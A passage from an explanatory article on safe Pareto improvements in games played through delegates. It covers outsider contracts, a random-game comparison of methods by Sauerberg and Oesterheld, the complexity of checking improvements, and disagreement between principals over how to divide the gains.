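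Such a contract can provide a safe improvement in almost any game where the total payoff varies, but it has its own conditions. The outsider must have no influence over the negotiation. The principals must not make other commitments before the sale that would raise the price, and must not change their beliefs about each other because of what the outsider pays. The improvement is safe only for the principals, since the outsider makes an ordinary bet and can lose money.

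To compare the other methods, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine options per player. Token games with payments between the players produced safe improvements much more often than plain token games or changes to delegates' payoffs, and the gains were larger. Token games in which players could destroy money also did better than those two methods. If players also rule out any option that is always worse than some random mix of others, safe improvements become 11.3% to 53.4% more common, depending on the method. Because the payoffs were random, these results don't measure how often real negotiations would allow a safe improvement.

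Checking a proposed improvement can be difficult too. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) proved in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* that deciding whether one game safely improves on another is co-NP-complete if the assumptions about how games correspond can take any form, so a fast general method is unlikely. Under more natural assumptions, such as the two about delegates above, a few simple rules of inference are enough.

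When several safe improvements exist, the principals may disagree about which to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that this problem tends to be easier when principals change their delegates' payoffs, and harder when they can pay each other, because payments let each side try to claim more of the gain. The same problem arises with the $60 left after a clash, since a $30/$30 split and a $40/$20 split are both safe for both principals. They need to agree on the division before they send their delegates.
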